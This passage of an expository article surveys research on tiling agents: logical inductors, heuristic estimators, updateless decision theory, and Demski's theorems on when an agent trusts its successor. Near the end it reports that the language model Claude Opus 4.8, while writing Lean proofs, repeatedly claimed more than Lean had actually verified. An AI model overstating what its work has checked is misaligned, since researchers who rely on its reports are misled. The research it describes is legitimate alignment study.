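| Today, buy one share in "φ and H" | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Later, sell one share in φ | more than +$0.90 | no trade |
| Total | more than +$0.04 | +$0.04 |

Once H has come true, a share in "φ and H" is as good as a share in φ, so the trader can sell φ without taking any risk. A market that kept making this mistake would lose at least 4 cents each time, without limit. (The actual theorem replaces the sharp boundary at p with a gradual one, because a trader's orders may not jump when a price crosses a line. It is the same concession to vagueness that made the reflection principle consistent.)

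The theorem covers an endless series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, one for each day. It guarantees that the shortfall allowed by the word "about" eventually becomes negligible, but it sets no bound on the shortfall on any particular day. If the first trillion days of prices were replaced with random numbers, the prices would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader could make only a finite profit from those days. So no finite test can show that a program fails the criterion, and an agent that must decide today whether to rely on its successor gets no guarantee about today.

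The theorem also does not show that the axioms are true. If the deductive process publishes theorems of U, the program comes to believe that PA is inconsistent, yet it relies on its later prices just as a program based on PA does. Its trust in a later belief is only as well founded as the belief itself. If the program expects to be confident tomorrow that someone will eventually press the button, it must be about as confident today. If nobody ever presses it and no proof settles the question, a trader who bet against a press never collects.

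A further problem is whether agents that act on such prices would approve one another, which involves decisions as well as beliefs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of work on the subject, lists two posts by the same author, "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" and "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

### Estimates that can be revised

A mathematician who cannot prove a statement can often give a good reason to expect it to be true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise. Their main example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows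 without limit as N increases, so we expect infinitely many pairs.

The presumption of independence is the rule that, when we have no information about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages. The rule also applies to computer code. For example, SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles data into 256 bits, and nobody can calculate directly whether some 256-bit input makes every output bit 0. If we treat the output bits, and the outputs for different inputs, as independent, the probability that such an input exists is about 63 per cent.

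A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. It always gives an estimate, and a further argument can always change it. Even a probability of 1 can be revised, since it reflects only the arguments given so far. A proof verifier, by contrast, gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, and that verdict is final.

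Christiano and colleagues propose that such an estimator might be able to trust itself. This is plausible because self-trust would commit an estimator to much less than it commits a theory. A theory that proves □φ → φ has to accept φ whenever a proof of φ exists and cannot take it back, whereas an estimator that trusts its own estimates need only use them by default, until it sees a reason not to. Löb's proof depends on deriving L once and for all and then building on it. That step is no longer secure if the estimate for L can change when someone points out how L was constructed.

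This is an unproved hope, because nobody has found a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that one should have, such as respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments, and estimating the sum of two quantities as the sum of their estimates. They know of no estimator that has all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If A and B are each either 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more about them, it estimates each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as ½. These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1.

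*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a 2024 follow-up by the same three researchers and two colleagues, comes closer to defining self-trust. An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, so if it uses the same arguments to estimate the difference between a quantity and its own estimate of that quantity, the result should be 0. The researchers also argue for stronger versions of this requirement, but found it hard to tell whether a given estimator meets them.

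An untrusted suggester could also mislead an estimator more easily than it could mislead a proof verifier with true axioms. Christiano and colleagues expect that even with a good estimator, a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse, and a suggester can choose which arguments to present. Suppose it proposes a program that searches for two consecutive primes above 3, then pays out $100. On the presumption of independence, there should be infinitely many such pairs, so the estimator gives the program a probability of 1 of succeeding. The estimate would fall to 0 if the estimator were also shown that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but the suggester can leave that argument out and present only valid ones.

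## Trust as having no wish to modify the successor

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, and an agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later ones. The definition does not refer to proof or truth. The agent compares the expected utility of modifying its successor with that of leaving it alone, as it would compare any two actions.

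The same definition applies between people and AI systems. People trust an AI system in this sense if they have no cause to wish it were different. An AI system trusts people if it has no wish to interfere with their decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

Trust of this kind depends on which modifications are possible, since an agent that has no way to change its successor trusts it trivially. It also depends on the agent's goals. An agent whose goal is to do harm has no reason to modify a successor with the same goal. The definition therefore fails the second test, whether a condition excludes bad agents. It does give a designer some assurance that a good agent will stay good once built.

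### Deciding before the evidence comes in

Many agents would fail to trust their own successors, and Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows why. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

Suppose the coin has landed heads. The two best-known theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, evaluate actions using the agent's current beliefs, so both recommend refusing. But before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that expects to meet Omega, and knows it will refuse, can gain an expected $45 by rewriting itself to pay.

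In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Such an agent pays the $10 without needing to bind itself in advance. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one contributor describes learning under UDT as reacting to new information the way one's past self would want.

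Some philosophers think the standard decision theories address which action is best now, while UDT addresses a different question, what kind of agent it is best to be. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski objects that the two questions can't be separated, because an agent is a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose. Even if they can be separated in general, an agent that can rewrite itself has to answer both, because choosing what kind of agent to be is one of its available actions.

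### Choosing a whole policy

A policy lists what the agent does after each possible observation. Write E(u | …) for the expected utility on a given supposition, calculated from the agent's prior (its beliefs before any observation). Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, deals with one observation at a time. After observation o, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E(u | my response to o is a).

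A year later Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses all its responses together. In UDT 1.1, it picks the policy π that maximises

E(u | my policy is π).

Demski and colleagues give every self-modifying action a harmless imitation so that they can compare policies that involve self-modification with those that don't. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to, and no observer could tell the difference. The effective policy replaces each modification with its imitation and adds the behaviour that the modification would have forced. It looks the same from outside and contains no self-modification.

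Their first theorem assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends solely on the agent's effective policy. A fair world may penalise an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Without some such assumption, a world could punish agents for staying as they are.

Any self-modifying policy has an effective version without self-modification, and by fairness the two have the same expected utility. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies the agent.

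Because of the word "strictly", the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will keep a safeguard whose removal makes no difference to its utility.

Another reason Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying is that one enormous calculation settles every response in advance, leaving the agent no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent has to do new work when it meets a new situation. Demski makes a similar complaint in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), which sets out his research plans, about results that use reflective oracles, which let an agent look up what its successor will do.

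### Two buttons

UDT 1.0 makes each decision only when it arises, but its separate decisions may not be coordinated. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of its choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs on both tries.

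Let q be the probability, according to the agent's prior, that its other self presses red. Then

- pressing red is worth 5q dollars, and
- pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars.

Red is better whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.8 on both tries, the agent expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red twice and earns $5. Its distrust of its other self turns out to be correct, because the other self reasons the same way.

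Now suppose that on the first try the agent can press green and also rewire itself to press green on the second. The agent does so because that is worth $10. It is right not to trust its successor. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem by comparing the four policies directly and choosing green twice. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if the experimenter didn't say which try it was, because a single response would then determine both presses.

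The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming Policy Coordination. This condition requires that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. The two-button agent violates it because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

Given fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. Fairness implies that its effective policy would be just as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the ordinary action the effective policy prescribes at that observation would look at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the supposition.

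Demski and colleagues call the coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable". It amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The theorem derives from this that the agent has no wish to change them. The proof does not depend on how the agent actually decides.

### Trusting a choice one has not yet made

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. The theorem covers modifications that change the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force any further modifications. Let m be an action that makes such a modification, and let b be the later action that m forces. The proof traces the expected utility through six rows, and its value never decreases from one row to the next.

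| Row | Expected utility of | Compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking m now | – | – |
| 2 | Imitating m now, if the later action is b | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | The best pair of an ordinary action now and any action later | At least as high | Row 2 is one such pair |
| 4 | The best ordinary action now, if the later action is whichever one belongs to the best pair | At least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
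| 5 | The best ordinary action now, if the later action is whichever one looks best by itself | Equal | Action Coordination |
| 6 | The best ordinary action now | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The modification m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing b is worth the same as imitating the modification and then choosing b anyway. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0. It doesn't have to know which action the rule will select, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle on this point.

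Under Action Coordination, the agent is certain that whichever later action looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. This still excludes the agent that expects its other self to press red, but it is weaker than an assumption in an earlier version of the proof. That assumption required that learning what the agent does at one observation never change which action is best at another. Even an agent that expects its other self to press green would violate it, because if it learned that its other self had pressed red, it would press red too.

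The argument depends mostly on the remaining assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax. "Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option that scores highest. Row 3 uses the agent's estimate for a specific, named pair of actions, but row 4 describes the later action only as "whichever one belongs to the best pair". The assumption requires the agent to value this unnamed choice at least as highly as the best choice it can name.

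Demski and colleagues criticise this themselves. The agent need not know which action it will choose, but it must either already know how good that action will be or overestimate its value. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The phrase "or else overestimate it" also weakens the theorem as a test of trustworthiness. An agent that greatly overvalues its later choices meets the assumption even if those choices are bad, and it will refuse modifications that would have helped.

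The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's reflective probabilities to avoid contradictions, but no computer could calculate those exactly. They expect the limit on self-modification can be relaxed a good deal, though probably not removed for agents that learn. A learning agent could never see all the consequences of permanently changing itself, so it couldn't learn whether the change was good.

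### When the highest estimate is too high

A small example shows how Faith in Joint Argmax can fail. Both this example and the link to Goodhart's law below are inferred from Demski and colleagues' assumption rather than stated by them.

Suppose the present action makes no difference, and the successor will later choose between jobs A and B, each really worth $50. The agent's estimate for each job is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low. This time it rates A at $60 and B at $40, so its best named choice is worth $60 by its own estimate. The agent has learned from long experience that whatever job it rates highest brings in $50. The assumption fails here because it requires this $50 to be at least as high as the $60 for the best named choice.

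The agent would therefore pay up to $10 to force its successor to choose A, although A is no better than B.

An ideal reasoner would apply what it has learned to each estimate, rate both jobs at $50, and so have no wish to interfere. A reasoner with limited time may not have applied its general experience to these particular estimates.

Goodhart's law applies here because the estimate is a proxy for value, and choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated jobs. The errors can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose there are ten jobs like A and B, with independent errors, and an eleventh that the agent correctly values at $55. The chance that at least one of the ten gets an estimate of $60 is 1023/1024, so the successor almost always takes a job worth $50 instead of the one worth $55. No estimate is off by more than $10, so the loss cannot exceed $20, but larger errors would allow larger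 losses.

In this case, a parent that knows how its successor chooses has good reason to modify it, perhaps by forcing it to take the eleventh job. An agent that expected $60 from its successor's choice would meet the assumption and see no need to modify the successor.

### A prior made before any thinking

UDT poses a further problem for limited reasoners because it requires them to act on their prior. *Coherent Care* considers this a real drawback of the theory, since someone has to specify the prior, including which mathematical truths it already contains. Causal and evidential decision theory require only the agent's present beliefs.

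A logical inductor is a market-like program that learns which sentences to believe, and the obvious prior for it is its prices on the first day. Demski and colleagues call such a prior terrible because the early prices can be almost anything. An agent that committed itself based on those prices would ignore everything it later worked out.

An agent that follows UDT doesn't always ignore what it has learned. For example, in another version of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips. The right policy depends on how Omega decides whether to pay on tails.

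- Omega may ask what the agent would do on heads after these particular practice flips. Paying is then worthwhile only if the probability of heads, estimated from the flips, is below 10/11.
- Omega may instead average over all the practice flips that the agent could have seen, and pay the $100 with the probability that the agent would hand over the $10. The agent should then always pay, whatever the flips suggest.

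So UDT uses the evidence when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want a limited reasoner to treat its own thinking in the same way, and to act on its later conclusions unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to achieve this. One difficulty is that an agent can change its mind just by thinking for longer, so a policy has to specify what the agent would do in every state of belief it might reach. Describing such a state takes a sentence far larger than any the inductor has yet priced. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the size problem but not with all the others.

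### Letting the shortfall shrink

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the third theorem's strongest assumption with something an agent could learn. The note is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. It appears on the personal site of a mathematics PhD student who gives only the name Ed and is presumably the author. The note reports no peer review or machine-checked proof, so its theorems are best treated as claims.

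The first step is sound. If the agent undervalues its unnamed later choice by at most ε, row 4 of the proof can fall below row 3 by at most ε. The remaining rows are equal, so the agent prefers m to the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the example with two jobs, ε is $10.

The note then places the agent in a long series of similar decisions, using Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of limited reasoners. In that theory, the agent tests promises of the form "this choice will bring at least so much" by acting on them and recording the result. The note argues that the shortfall and the errors in the steps for Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure all approach zero when averaged over the rounds so far. It also argues that the agent needs no separate belief in its own reliability, because it acts directly on its estimates and not on judgments about them.

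An average can approach zero while large errors continue. Suppose the agent has a strong wish to modify itself on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and none on the others. This happens only seven times in the first million rounds, but one irreversible modification may destroy the property that was supposed to tile.

The main version also restricts the problems the agent can face. The agent's action at one observation must carry no information about its action at the other, and one present action must be best whatever the later action is. The two-button task breaks the second condition because the best press depends on the other press. The note offers a way to drop the independence requirement, but the agent may then settle for a policy that is not the best available.

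A different version removes both conditions by making the agent explore. The agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. In the two-button task, it would eventually discover that pressing green twice pays $10. It has to compare pairs of actions to discover this, which brings it closer to UDT 1.1, where the agent chooses everything together. The version without exploration also seems to rely on the agent learning the value of pairs it may have stopped trying.

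Exploration was already an obstacle in earlier work on probabilistic tiling. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* relies on the successor choosing the highest-scoring action, and assumes that the successor could take any action a modification would make it take. An agent that sometimes explores doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, so the argument fails. Yet the agent needs to explore, because conditional probabilities are undefined for actions it is certain never to take. The note makes exploration ever rarer and so treats the resulting loss as negligible on average. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions another early result, a limited tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction.

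### One reasoner judging another

Demski no longer works on agents that demand proof. In the discussion beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, he says that results based on probabilities look strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove that a whole system is safe, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong, than to try to prove every action safe.

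His next paper, *Communication & Trust*, removes one of the artificial features of the 2025 theorems, which treat self-modifying actions as a separate class with certain effects. According to *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), the agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, because a real machine might damage itself by accident while doing something else.

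Demski has since put the search for a perfect decision theory aside. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes his current work in *Abram Demski*. He studies two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. This is a harder case than an agent judging its own later prices, because the two inductors may have learned different things in different ways.

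Demski describes this work, done with Anson Berns, in *What comes with cheap math* (2026). They take a criterion of trustworthiness from research on when to defer to someone else's judgment, translate it into logical induction, and ask which proposed systems would meet it. Berns has concentrated on ruling out approaches, and Demski on finding ones that work.

The language model Claude Opus 4.8 produced much of the mathematics and also wrote proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. When Demski described the project, he hadn't yet read the Lean proofs or even the exact statements of the theorems. His questions to the model about them had several times exposed large gaps between its claims and what Lean had verified. He expected to find more, and planned to rewrite the results himself before publishing them.

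The model of trust is also deliberately simple. It leaves out updatelessness, so its agents would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. It does not cover predictions that come true because someone made them, like the two-button agent's expectation of red. Demski warns that Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions model the world well.
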